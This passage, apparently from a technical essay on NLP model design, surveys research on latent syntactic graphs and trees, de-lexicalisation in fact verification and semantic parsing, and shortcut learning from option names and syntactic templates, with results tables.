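Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "hörte" divides its weight equally between "auf" and "Jahren". On top of plain embeddings, the rate might be −0.4 for "auf" and 0 for "Jahren". The average is −0.2, so the slope for "auf" is ½ × (−0.4 + 0.2) = −0.1, and training raises its score. On top of an LSTM, the rates might be −0.02 and −0.01, because the vector for "hörte" already contains most of the necessary information and the vector for "Jahren" also contains some information about "auf". The slope for "auf" is then −0.0025, forty times smaller in magnitude.

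The formula also explains how a useless graph can persist. Once one head has nearly all the weight, a_ij is close to 0 for every other head, and g_ij is close to the average for the chosen one. All the slopes are therefore near zero, so training barely changes the graph.

### Latent graphs in translation

Bastings, Aziz and colleagues (2019) compared these three encoders under the same graph in *Modeling Latent Sentence Structure in Neural Machine Translation*. The graph is latent, meaning the model infers it while learning to translate, without training on labelled parses.

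The component that builds the graph has its own bidirectional LSTM, which reads the source sentence and computes two vectors for each word, a query for its role as a dependent and a key for its role as a possible head. The score for word k as the head of word i is the dot product of i's query and k's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A word cannot be its own head.

The component then samples weights from a Concrete distribution by adding random noise to the scores, dividing the results by a number called the temperature, and applying the softmax. At a low temperature, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the sample resembles a choice of one head. But the weights still vary smoothly with the scores, which backpropagation requires. Bastings and colleagues started the temperature at 2 and lowered it by 1% after each pass through the data.

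The second component translates the sentence with a separate encoder, a graph convolution and an LSTM decoder with attention. The graph convolution updates each word's vector using the vectors of its heads, in proportion to the sampled weights. The two components share word embeddings, but otherwise only the graph passes from the first to the second. This matters for the comparison, because otherwise the first component's LSTM could pass its contextual representations to a translator that is supposed to have only embeddings.

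The baselines have no graph, but an extra layer keeps their translation component the same size. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the score without the graph, then with it.

| Encoder | German–English | English–German | Japanese–English | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
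| Embeddings | 22.7 → 24.0 | 17.9 → 18.7 | 18.1 → 23.2 | 18.1 → 24.3 |
| Convolutional | 23.6 → 24.6 | 19.1 → 20.3 | 23.0 → 24.6 | 24.6 → 26.7 |
| LSTM | 27.6 → 27.2 | 22.4 → 22.4 | 26.0 → 26.0 | 28.7 → 29.1 |

The graph closed more than half of the gap between embeddings and the plain LSTM on both Japanese tasks. It improved the convolutional model by 1.0 to 2.1 points on every task, but changed the LSTM's score by at most 0.4 points in either direction.

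### Reading the graphs

Bastings and colleagues used two measures to describe the resulting graphs. Entropy measures how widely a word's weight is spread over candidate heads. It is zero if one head has all the weight, and on their scale it would be 28.7 if the weight were spread evenly for every word. Head distance is the number of positions between a word and its most likely head.

| Encoder | Entropy, Japanese–English | Entropy, English–Japanese | Head distance, Japanese–English | Head distance, English–Japanese |
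|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.49 | 0.42 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Convolutional | 1.21 | 1.47 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| LSTM | 0.51 | 0.00 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

In the English–Japanese model with an LSTM, each word put practically all its weight on one head, usually a nearby one. Bastings and colleagues inspected examples and found that the graphs had become trivial. This fits the argument about slopes. If an LSTM has already spread information through the sentence, a neighbour's vector may serve as well as a distant word's, and nothing in training favours links to distant words.

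The Japanese–English model fits this pattern less well. Its LSTM graphs had almost the same entropy and head distance as the embedding model's graphs, although adding the graph improved the embedding model by 5.1 points and the LSTM by nothing. The two measures describe a graph's shape but don't show whether the decoder uses it. Low entropy can also be a good sign, because a correct dependency parse links every word except the root to exactly one head and so has zero entropy. Many of the heads in such a parse are also neighbouring words.

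### The LSTM still translated best

On all four tasks, the LSTM without a graph scored higher than either of the weaker encoders with one. Weakening the encoder made the graph useful, but adding the graph did not fully make up for the drop in scores. For someone who only wants good translations of similar sentences, the LSTM without a graph is the better choice.

That is a fair objection to using weak encoders in general, but it does not show which rule the LSTM learned. The test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences, so an LSTM relying on a regularity in those sources would have kept its high score. A redundant graph does not prove that the LSTM took a shortcut either, because the LSTM may have computed the relation between "hörte" and "auf" in its own vectors. In both cases, the designer can no longer use the graph to see which words the translation depended on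 or to constrain the translation.

### Swapping in arbitrary trees

A more direct test is to replace the structure with an arbitrary one and measure how much accuracy falls. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) includes such a test for natural language inference. The models follow a binary tree, repeatedly merging two neighbouring words or phrases into one vector until a single vector represents the sentence. The trees came from a conventional parser, from random merging, or from splitting each phrase roughly in half, which keeps the tree balanced.

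They ran each version with and without a leaf encoder, a bidirectional recurrent network that reads the sentence before the tree combines anything. The table gives accuracy on two inference datasets, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI.

| Source of trees | SNLI, with leaf encoder | SNLI, without | MultiNLI, with leaf encoder | MultiNLI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 81.9% | 81.7% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
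| Balanced | 81.9% | 81.3% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Random | 81.6% | 80.4% | 68.0% | 66.2% |

Without the leaf encoder, parser trees beat random trees by 1.3 points on SNLI and 1.4 on MultiNLI. With it, the advantage shrank to 0.3 and 0.2. This fits the idea that the encoder makes the tree redundant, since the choice of tree should matter less once each word's vector already describes its surroundings. But the differences are small and each figure is for the best of five runs, so the evidence is only suggestive. An ordinary LSTM with no tree reached 82.6% on SNLI and 69.1% on MultiNLI, higher than any result in the table.

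### Trees learned from a task

Williams and colleagues focused on models that learn their own trees from the inference labels. One, RL-SPINN, reads from left to right. At each step it either shifts the next word onto a stack or reduces the top two items to one phrase. Reinforcement learning favours sequences of choices that lead to correct labels. The other model, ST-Gumbel, scores all pairs of neighbouring words or phrases, merges the highest-scoring pair and repeats.

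F1 measures how many phrases two trees share, with 100 for identical trees. RL-SPINN's trees had an F1 of 95.0 against strictly left-branching trees, which add one word at a time to everything before it. A tree model that always branches left is roughly a recurrent network reading the sentence in order. The parser can learn to do this very easily, by raising one bias so that it reduces whenever it can.

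Removing the leaf encoder did not stop RL-SPINN from producing left-branching trees. Its score against them rose to 99.1, so a separate sequence encoder cannot be the whole explanation. The network that combines phrases is powerful enough to act as a sequence encoder when the tree is left-branching.

ST-Gumbel slightly outperformed the plain LSTM, with 83.3% on SNLI and 69.5% on MultiNLI. But its trees matched the parser's trees on MultiNLI less closely than random trees did, scoring 23.7 compared with 27.0. It learned some regularities, such as joining a negation word to the next word in about 67% of cases, compared with 34% in random trees. This grouping works for some phrases, but in "not at all" it produces the odd unit "not at".

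Williams and colleagues also checked whether different runs of a model found the same trees. ST-Gumbel's runs scored 49.9 against each other, above the 32.6 for random trees. RL-SPINN's trees were the most consistent, at 92.7, but the model had learned to branch left almost every time, so consistency between runs is a poor test by itself.

Better optimisation makes the trees less uniform without making them syntactic. *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers* (2018) trained a shift-reduce parser by backpropagation instead of reinforcement learning, and used no leaf encoder. On the combined SNLI and MultiNLI data, its trees scored 40.6 against left-branching trees, far below RL-SPINN's 99.1. But they scored only 23.5 against the reference parser's trees, again below random. The model still reached 69.0% on MultiNLI with word vectors a third as long as those Williams and colleagues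 used.

Removing the sequence encoder is therefore not enough when the task gives little reward for correct syntax. Some grammar induction methods change the reward by compressing the sentence, so that a good tree helps to reconstruct it.

### Trees that help for other reasons

A tree can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to grammar. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared parser trees with three trivial trees (balanced, left-branching and right-branching) on ten tasks, including topic classification, inference and translation. With or without a leaf encoder, parser trees never beat the best trivial tree by more than 0.3 points. Taking the best of three gives the trivial trees some advantage, but parser trees were clearly behind on several tasks.

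The largest difference was in a task where the model compresses a sentence into one vector and then reconstructs it. Adding a leaf encoder raised the BLEU score from 44.3 to 72.9 with parser trees and from 54.7 to 80.4 with right-branching trees. The encoder thus mattered more than the choice of tree, but it was not masking an advantage of parser trees, which scored lower even without it.

Shi and colleagues attribute the right-branching result to the position of the first words. In a right-branching tree, these words pass through the fewest steps on their way to the sentence vector, so the vector preserves them better. A left-to-right decoder needs them first, and an early mistake harms the rest of the output.

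Balanced trees have a different advantage because no word is far from the top. To test this, Shi and colleagues generated random trees that varied gradually from left-branching to balanced. On three tasks (classifying the relation between two nouns, translation and reconstruction), performance generally rose as the trees became shallower. ST-Gumbel's trees are also shallow, which may explain part of its success. Their average word depth is 4.1, compared with 3.9 for balanced trees and 8.6 for RL-SPINN.

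If a model with parse trees beats a sequence model, the gain may therefore come from shorter paths. A fairer comparison is with the same model given trivial trees. Shi and colleagues point to evidence that recurrent encoders learn some syntax implicitly, so they do not conclude that parse trees are useless. This implicit learning would also explain why adding parse trees helps so little.

### Removing the extra encoders from a parser

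The evidence so far shows that a strong encoder can make structure unnecessary. In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2017) found a case where redundant encoders also made a model slightly worse. The model, a recurrent neural network grammar, generates a sentence together with its parse tree. It trains on labelled trees, so the structure is not latent.

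The model keeps three records of its progress: a stack of finished and unfinished phrases, a list of the words generated so far, and a list of past actions, such as opening or closing a phrase. A separate LSTM encodes each record. When a phrase is complete, a composition function replaces its parts on the stack with a single vector. The lists of words and actions never go through this step, but together they determine the whole tree, so the model can bypass the composed phrases.

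Kuncoro and colleagues retrained the model with different records removed. They measured parsing with F1, this time also counting phrase labels, and language modelling with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between.

| Records the model keeps | Parsing F1 | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack, words and actions | 93.3 | 105.2 |
| Stack and words | 93.2 | 105.7 |
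| Stack and actions | 93.3 | 106.1 |
| Words and actions | 92.5 | 113.1 |
| Stack only | 93.6 | 101.2 |

The version that reached 93.6 lacked the LSTMs over generated words and past actions but kept the LSTM over the stack and the bidirectional LSTM inside the composition function. The result therefore shows that this parser worked best when all its information about earlier words came through the composed phrases, not that a parser works best without sequence encoders. Without the stack, the parser's perplexity was almost the same as the 113.4 of an ordinary LSTM language model.

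In principle, the full model could have learned to ignore the two extra records. Kuncoro and colleagues conjecture that it instead overfitted to patterns in them that explained the training data but did not generalise. They did not identify any such pattern, and the gain of 0.3 in F1 from removing both records is small. Perplexity also improved, by a larger margin. Removing only one of the records brought no benefit, possibly because the model could still use the other to bypass the stack.

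### Syntax and other solutions in one Transformer

Every attention layer in a Transformer already contains something like a latent graph. The graph component of Bastings and colleagues scores each word's possible heads with the same scaled dot product that attention uses, and a Transformer computes several such sets of weights in each layer. A tree placed on top therefore helps only if it adds something that all these graphs lack. The same problem applies to networks of modules that take a Transformer's contextual vectors as input.

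The Transformer might use its internal graphs to process syntax, or it might do so another way. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, examined the internals of small Transformers that they trained from scratch on synthetic sentences. The tasks were English-to-Japanese translation and conversion to logical forms. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. One test attached them to indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat"), and another to subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

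The model scored 99.9% on translations like those in training, but 47.0% on the indirect-object test and 0.0% on the subject test. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork, a part of the trained network that does better with the other connections switched off. They found one that scored 91.4% on indirect objects and another that scored 57.0% on subjects. Because the search could only remove connections, these scores suggest that the trained network already contained much of a solution. They do not measure what the original model could do unaided, since the search used examples of the new patterns to decide which connections to keep.

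To find out what the subnetworks relied on, Kumon and Yanaka erased syntactic information from the vectors at every layer. Their method removes whatever a linear classifier could use to recover a chosen feature, such as where phrases begin and end. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero on both tasks, so the model had evidently used syntax.

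In a narrower test, Kumon and Yanaka erased only the information about phrases modifying indirect objects, which a compositional solution to the indirect-object test would need. Accuracy fell, but much less than when they erased all the phrase boundaries. They conclude that the subnetwork combines syntactic features with a solution that does not depend on them. Their conclusion assumes that the erasure removed every usable trace of the feature, including any that a linear classifier would miss. The near-total failure after the broader erasure makes this assumption plausible but doesn't prove it for the narrower feature.

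The non-syntactic part also appeared earlier in training. In translation, accuracy after erasure changed little after epoch 200 of 500, while the intact subnetwork kept improving. This fits gradient descent's tendency to learn easier rules first, though here the model kept the easier rule alongside the syntactic one.

The subject test showed something closer to a shortcut. When Kumon and Yanaka erased the information about phrases modifying direct objects, the subnetwork's accuracy on this test rose considerably, especially for logical forms. The network had apparently learned to associate modification with direct objects, the only position where it appeared in training.

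Kumon and Yanaka also changed the training data. Adding sentences with relative clauses modifying direct and indirect objects raised the original model's accuracy on the indirect-object test by about 40 points. Most of this gain disappeared when they erased the relevant syntactic features. The extra examples had made syntax more useful to the model without weakening its encoder. However, the experiments used small models and artificial sentences.

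### When every tree has the same shape

The training data can also make part of the structured computation unnecessary. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) analysed Transformers that predict the next token in sentences from artificial grammars. In these grammars, hidden symbols at the top of a tree expand into symbols below them, and the bottom level is the sentence.

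The best possible prediction takes two passes through the tree. The upward pass combines the tokens so far into estimates of the hidden symbols above them. The downward pass starts at the top and works towards the next token, one level at a time. At each level, it combines the estimate from above, d_ℓ, with what the upward pass found in the neighbouring branches, u_(ℓ−1):

d_(ℓ−1) = f_(ℓ−1)(d_ℓ, u_(ℓ−1))

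If all trees have the same shape, each of these steps is a fixed function of the token's position. Substituting each step into the next gives a single function, d₀ = F(u₀, …, u_(L−1)), where d₀ is the prediction and L is the depth of the tree. A Transformer can compute F in its last layer and skip the downward pass. Doshi and colleagues credit this result to Zhou, Wang and Yang, and call the computation "encoder-only", even though the Transformers are ordinary next-token predictors. For a tree of depth 4, the computation takes five steps instead of seven.

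The saving depends on the tree's shape being fixed in advance. In a binary tree over eight tokens, the seventh token always begins the last pair. If a node can have either two or three children, the seventh token might begin a new group or complete a group of three. The network then has to infer the shape from the tokens, and a single function tied to position no longer works.

Doshi and colleagues tested which computation trained Transformers used by generating pairs of languages that shared the upper levels of the grammar, then measuring how similarly each layer represented a sentence and its translation. Similarity should peak in the middle layers under the two-pass computation and just before the last layer under the encoder-only computation. With fixed tree shapes and no mixing of languages, the Transformers matched the encoder-only pattern. When each lower branch had a 10% chance of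 switching to the other language, they matched the two-pass pattern, presumably because the network had to determine which language's rules applied next.

When tree shapes varied, the similarity was again greatest in the middle layers. This is consistent with a two-pass computation, but the evidence is indirect because a similarity profile does not identify the individual steps. The argument about shape also does not rule out a network that first infers the tree and then predicts in fewer steps.

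The encoder-only computation gives exactly the right probabilities as long as the tree's shape stays fixed, so no in-distribution test could detect it from the answers, though a test with differently shaped trees could. Designers who want a network to work through a tree should therefore vary the shape of the trees in training.

### What the attention theorem leaves open

According to a March 2026 theorem in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, full attention generally prevents a network from processing two segments independently, even though a network might seem to need full attention to infer such shapes. The paper defines independence to mean that the first segment's part of the output does not depend on the second segment at all.

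The proof follows one word, i, through the first attention layer. Its new vector is

h′_i = Σ α_ij V h_j (over words j in the first segment) + Σ α_ij V h_j (over words j in the second segment)

where α_ij is the attention weight, h_j is the vector of word j, and V is a matrix of parameters. Softmax makes every weight positive. Except at special parameter settings, changing a word in the second segment therefore changes the second sum, and with it the vector of a word in the first segment.

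This shows that a vector inside the network changes, but the network's answer may stay the same. A translator or parser usually outputs the token with the highest score, so if the right token leads by 4 points, a disturbance of 0.01 doesn't change the output. Training can also make the disturbance extremely small. For example, lowering an attention score by 20 multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by about two billionths. Yang and colleagues used a similar penalty to make a full-trace Transformer imitate a frame-by-frame one. A Transformer could therefore violate the definition in its internal vectors and still give the compositional answer on every sentence in a test.

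The theorem does not predict failure on longer sentences either. Attention weights that training has made small may grow when the input is longer than any in training, but according to the paper, performance could get worse gradually, suddenly or not at all. A proof assistant has checked the abstract result that a decoder cannot both compose segments independently and mix information across them, but the step from that result to softmax attention has only been proved by hand.

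The paper's experiments show a large difference, but on a very different task. Networks drew loops around two touching circles, following instructions of one or two letters in training and up to ten in the test. At ten letters, a Transformer's error was ten times that of a decoder that drew each segment separately and joined the results. But even at two letters, a length it had trained on, the Transformer put only 33% of segments on the correct circle. The other decoder had the correct way of combining segments built in. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a Transformer learns when it fits its training data well.

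Strict independence can also be the wrong goal in ordinary language. The German "Er hörte" should become "He stopped" if the particle "auf" follows, which may come much later in the sentence, and "He heard" in a sentence without it. A decoder that translated "Er hörte" before it had access to "auf" would satisfy the definition of independence but mistranslate the verb when "auf" follows.

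## Removing word identity from the input

Weakening the encoder made graphs and trees more useful, but it also made translations worse. Designers can instead keep a strong encoder and use de-lexicalisation, which replaces words or names with placeholders before the encoder receives the sentence. The encoder can still mix information from the whole sentence, but that information no longer includes the words that were replaced.

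Designers usually replace words that change with the topic, such as names, numbers, nouns and verbs. They keep function words such as "which", "no" and "than" because these show how the sentence fits together. The replacement can be a type, so that "Singapore Airlines" becomes `organization`. An indexed placeholder such as `organization-1` also shows when two mentions refer to the same company. A random name such as `xg6a6` hides the type as well.

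Some tasks need the original words in the answer. With indexed placeholders, the program that made the replacements can look up what `organization-1` stood for. With bare types, another component has to work out which organisation belongs where.

### Checking claims without names

A fact verification model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) noticed in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* that 31 of 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author" had the same label. A model could learn to answer from that phrase and ignore the evidence.

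They tried several replacements, using an automatic tagger to find the names, dates and numbers:

| Input | Claim | End of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service | on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines |
| Names deleted | With, the entered commercial service | on with |
| Types | With `organization`, the `miscellaneous` entered commercial service | on `date` with `organization` |
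| Indexed placeholders | With `organization-c1`, the `misc-c1` entered commercial service | on `date-e2` with `organization-c1` |

The letter c marks something in the claim, and e marks something that appears only in the evidence. Another version also replaced ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with indexed categories such as `artifact` and `motion`.

Suntwal and colleagues trained the same attention-based model on each version of two datasets, FEVER and the Fake News Challenge (FNC). They then tested whether a model trained on one dataset worked on the other. The FNC column uses the challenge's own scoring metric.

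| Input | FEVER to FEVER | FEVER to FNC | FNC to FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 48.9% | about 41.2% |
| Names deleted | 75.3% | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Types | 76.2% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Indexed placeholders | 82.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Indexed placeholders and word categories | 75.3% | 46.7% | 51.8% |

Bare types did worse than the original text in all three columns. Checking a claim requires determining whether the evidence is about the same airline, and two copies of `organization` don't show that. The indexes restore this information without identifying the airline, and they were the only replacement that helped in both directions.

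It is less clear how much to remove. Replacing the ordinary words too gave the best transfer from FNC to FEVER, but it lowered the score on FNC itself from 65.9% to 45.5%. The tagger also made mistakes, such as recognising "Airbus A380" in the claim but missing "A380" in the evidence, so the two mentions were no longer linked.

### One question through the delexicalizer

A semantic parser turns a question into a logical form, a small program that runs on a database. *Decoupling Structure and Lexicon for Zero-Shot Semantic Parsing* (Herzig and Berant, 2018) describes a parser for the zero-shot setting, where the questions are about a subject that is missing from the training data. For example, a parser that has never trained on recipes might receive the question "Which recipe needs no more than two ingredients?"

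The delexicalizer first turns the question into "Which NOUN VERB no more than NUM NOUN?" It replaces every verb except forms of "be" and "do", and every noun except "average", "total" and "number", which describe operations useful in any domain. It also replaces numbers, dates and names from the database. It is harder to tell which adjectives are specific to a domain, so the delexicalizer replaces an adjective only if it appears in no other domain's training data.

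A network with an LSTM encoder and decoder then translates the placeholders into an abstract logical form:

`Type.$ENT_TYPE ⊓ R[λx.count($REL.x)].≤.$NUM`

This describes things of a given type that have at most a given number of related things. The symbols beginning with a dollar sign are slots. The question "What meetings have no more than 3 attendees?" has the same abstract logical form, so the network can learn this structure from calendar questions and use it for recipe questions.

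Next, a second network, the aligner, estimates which question word each slot refers to. Nobody had labelled these links, so Herzig and Berant first ran a standard alignment program on the training examples with their original words. They then trained the aligner to reproduce the program's links from the placeholders alone. In this example, the aligner should link `$ENT_TYPE` to the first NOUN, `$REL` to the second and `$NUM` to NUM.

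Only now do the real words return. Each candidate c from the recipe database receives a score for slot i:

score(c) = Σ p_ij × sim(w_j, c) (over all words j in the question)

Here p_ij is the probability that slot i refers to word j, and sim is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between that word's pre-trained vector and the vector for c's description. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that `$REL` gives "ingredients" a probability of 0.9 and "needs" 0.1. If the relation `IngredientOf` has similarities of 0.95 and 0.6 to these words, its score is 0.915. A relation for the type of cuisine with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.68.

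The parser tries combinations of candidates in descending order of total score. It stops at the first combination that runs without errors and uses each number, date and name exactly once. The word "ingredients" can therefore influence which relation fills a slot, but not the structure around it.

This division assumes that each word belongs either to the structure or to the subject. Herzig and Berant give "cheapest" as a word that belongs to both. In "the cheapest restaurant", it refers to price, which only some databases contain, and it indicates a minimum, an operation that works in any domain. Replacing the word with ADJ removes the information that the question is about a minimum, while keeping it leaves the reference to price in the input. A placeholder for superlatives would only partly solve this, because "cheapest" and "most expensive" would look the same. Networks that keep word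 identity but route it separately from grammatical roles don't have to discard either part.

### What the abstraction costs

Herzig and Berant tested the parser on seven domains, each time training it on the other domains. They counted an answer as correct if running the logical form gave the right result.

| Input and training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real words, target domain | 74.8% |
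| Placeholders, target domain | 58.5% |
| Placeholders, other domains only | 53.4% |
| Real words, other domains only | 0.6% |

The parser in the last row could output only database terms from its training data, so it had little chance of answering questions about a new database. Replacing each of these terms with the most similar one from the new database still gave a score of only 5.4%. With placeholders, moving to a new domain lowered the score by only 5.1 points, but the abstraction lowered it by 16.3 points even when the parser trained on the target domain. The zero-shot parser did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 400 hand-labelled questions from the new domain, so it's most useful where labelled data are scarce.

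Most of the difficulty was in predicting the structure. On the development data, the network's first choice of abstract logical form was exactly right for 49.1% of questions. When the structure was right, the parser filled all the slots correctly 77.0% of the time.

The parser did worst on Blocks, a domain of questions about the positions of shapes, where it reached 28.3%, compared with 59.9% for the ordinary parser trained on Blocks. The delexicalizer keeps prepositions because they usually belong to the structure, but in Blocks "above" and "below" are relations in the database. Herzig and Berant also left out an eighth domain and 68% of the examples in another, because their logical forms had a structure that was absent elsewhere. The 53.4% therefore mostly measures how well the parser handles new words in familiar structures, rather than how well it handles new structures.

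### Programs that are right by accident

Sometimes the training data give only the answer to a question, not the program that should produce it. The learner must then search for a program that gives the right answer, and may find one that does so for the wrong reason. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, studied a dataset where this happens constantly. Each example pairs a sentence with a picture of coloured shapes, and the answer is either true or false.

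If the sentence "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" is true of a picture, a program that only checks for something yellow will also return "true". Even a random program has about a 1 in 2 chance of being right. The dataset pairs each sentence with four pictures, so Goldman and colleagues rewarded a program only if it was right about all four, which reduces a random program's chance to about 1 in 16.

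Abstraction lets the learner combine evidence from different sentences. Goldman and colleagues wrote 25 rules that sort words into seven groups, such as colours, shapes and numbers. The rules turn "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" into the same abstract sentence. During training, a cache records how often each abstract program succeeds for that abstract sentence. When another sentence of the same form appears, the learner takes the most successful programs from the cache, fills in the new colours and shapes, and adds them to its search.

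A program that gave the right answers for the yellow squares by chance has to do so again for the blue circles. If it had an independent 50% chance of being right on each picture, its chance of passing both tests would be 1 in 256. But natural examples aren't independent, and a program that ignores part of every sentence could still do well. In about half of the errors that Goldman and colleagues examined, the sentence gave two or more conditions for an object, and the parser dropped one or combined them wrongly.

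Goldman and colleagues also wrote programs for 106 abstract sentences by hand and filled them with different words to produce 6,158 training examples. The final parser reached 82.5% accuracy on the hidden test set, compared with 67.8% for the best earlier system. On the development set, accuracy was 85.7%, and it fell to 77.2% without the cache, 71.4% without the generated examples and 58.2% without either. Always answering "true" would score 55.3%. Rewarding programs for a single picture instead of all four also lowered accuracy to 58.2%, so the abstraction was not enough by itself.

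The abstract sentences change which programs this parser learns from, but its encoder still receives the original words, so the gain is not evidence for an input bottleneck.

### Option names and their descriptions

Replacing words everywhere removes information, so a designer might instead add renamed copies of some training examples and leave the rest unchanged. Recent experiments with typed decision models show when this works. These models read a text and a question, then choose from a list of options without generating text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a description, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The description is supposed to state the rule, with the name serving only as a label.

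In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an option's name conflicts with its description. They swapped the descriptions of "yes" and "no" and checked whether the model still chose the same description. Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, chose a different description on 76.9% of 1,200 questions. When the options were named 0 and 1, it did so on 6.5%, and random strings gave similar results. Jev, a commercial model, chose a different description on 32.5% of questions with "yes" and "no" and 2.1% with 0 and 1.

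The simplest remedy is to remove the names. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, changed one line of code so that Laya received only the descriptions. Without retraining, this raised accuracy from 74.2% to 89.1% on a test where only the descriptions contained the rule, but lowered it from 84.9% to 80.7% on ordinary tasks with informative names.

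Option names matter less when every option has a description. According to *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), shortening option names to one word lowered scores by 10.7 points on one catalogue of software tools. But when every option had a description, replacing the names with arbitrary identifiers lowered scores by only 0.8 points.

### Why neutral names were not enough

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) tried to train Laya to follow the descriptions while keeping the names. They started with 2,818 synthetic training examples and made several versions with different kinds of renamed copies. Some copies had neutral names, such as letters, numbers or random strings. Others had shifted names, with each option's name moved to the next option's description.

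The test used 951 questions in which department names were shifted to other departments' descriptions. Suppose a customer asks about an invoice. The description "invoices, payments and refunds" has the name "technical", while "billing" is paired with another department's description. A model that follows the descriptions chooses "technical", while one that follows the names chooses "billing".

| Renamed copies in training | Correct with original names | Follows the description after the shift | Follows the name after the shift |
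|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 33.1% | 58.8% |
| Neutral names only | 85.7% | 41.0% | 51.6% |
| Shifted names only | 88.0% | 87.2% | 6.8% |
| Both kinds | 87.5% | 82.0% | 10.9% |

The neutral names made little or no difference. Without renaming, repeated training runs followed the name on 47.8% to 58.8% of questions, so the 51.6% with neutral names is within the normal variation.

The likely reason is that the neutral copies trained a skill the model already had. Even without renamed copies in training, it scored 85.3% when the options were named A, B and C. It could read the descriptions but didn't rely on them when the options had meaningful names. A model that follows the name if it means something, and otherwise reads the description, gets all the neutral copies and the original examples right, so training on them doesn't correct this behavior. Adding isolated frames to a full-trace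 model's training data has the same weakness.

Following the name gives the wrong answer in the shifted copies, so this rule no longer fits the data. The model might instead have learned to undo the shift by choosing the option before the one with the right name. Khan and colleagues tested for this by rearranging the names in other ways. The model trained on shifted names then followed the name on 1.0% of questions, compared with 67.8% for the model trained without renaming.

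The improvement carried over only partly to new sets of options. Khan and colleagues trained two more models, one with renamed copies and one without, leaving out all examples about hardware failures or sentiment. When tested on those subjects, the model trained with renamed copies followed the name on 27.3% of the questions, and the other did so on 68.2%. On the subjects included in training, the rates were 9.2% and 53.7%.

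Varying the names has limits. In *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, Beskorovainyi (2026) compared two versions of a Russian-language decision model, the later one trained on option names written in several forms. The later version did better on unfamiliar words such as jargon. But after Beskorovainyi removed names related to those in training, it got only 6.1% right on meaningless codes with eighteen options, where guessing would get 5.6%.

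### Blocking attention to the names

Laya puts a marker token in front of each option and calculates the option's score from the marker's final vector. Khan and colleagues tested how the name reaches the score by stopping each marker from attending to its own option's name. They ran the test on 320 of the shifted questions, using the model trained without renamed copies.

Blocking this attention in just four of the 28 layers (14 to 17) reduced the share of questions on which the model followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention to the description in the same layers raised the share to 86.2%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options changed the share by less than six points.

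In this model, the encoder leaked the name mostly through the marker's direct attention to it. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the names in every layer, the model followed the name on only 3.8% of questions. The marker could also have picked up the name indirectly, from words in the description that had attended to it, but blocking the description's attention to the name in every layer didn't reduce the shortcut.

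The model trained with both kinds of renamed copies still used the names. It followed them on 11.2% of the 320 questions, and on 55.9% when Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions in the same four layers. Training had made the descriptions outweigh the names without removing the shortcut. This may be a problem when a description is vague or missing, though the name is then the only useful information left.

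For the same reason, blocking attention to the names can lower accuracy. When Khan and colleagues deleted all the descriptions, the model trained without renaming still got 83.8% of the 951 questions right from the names. With attention to the names blocked in layers 14 to 17, it got only 61.5%. They recommend this blocking as a diagnostic, not for everyday use. All their questions were synthetic and covered only four sets of options, so information from the names might take a different path in longer texts or other models.

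### Grammatical patterns can be shortcuts too

Some shortcuts don't depend on particular words. In our sum, the rule "return whatever `double` returned" would still work if every digit were replaced with an indexed placeholder. The indexed placeholders in fact verification also make it clearer which names the claim and the evidence share. This helped on FEVER and FNC, but shared words also misled the natural language inference models.

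Grammar can also provide a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 examples built from pairs of related items in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own template. A country fact, for example, could use the wording "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", followed by the country. They made the wording vague so that only the template, not the sentence's meaning, would point to a subject.

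They then tested each of the same pairs with its own template and with one from another subject, such as artistic genres. They also changed the words in several ways. Each cell gives accuracy with the pair's own template, then with the other subject's.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
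| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
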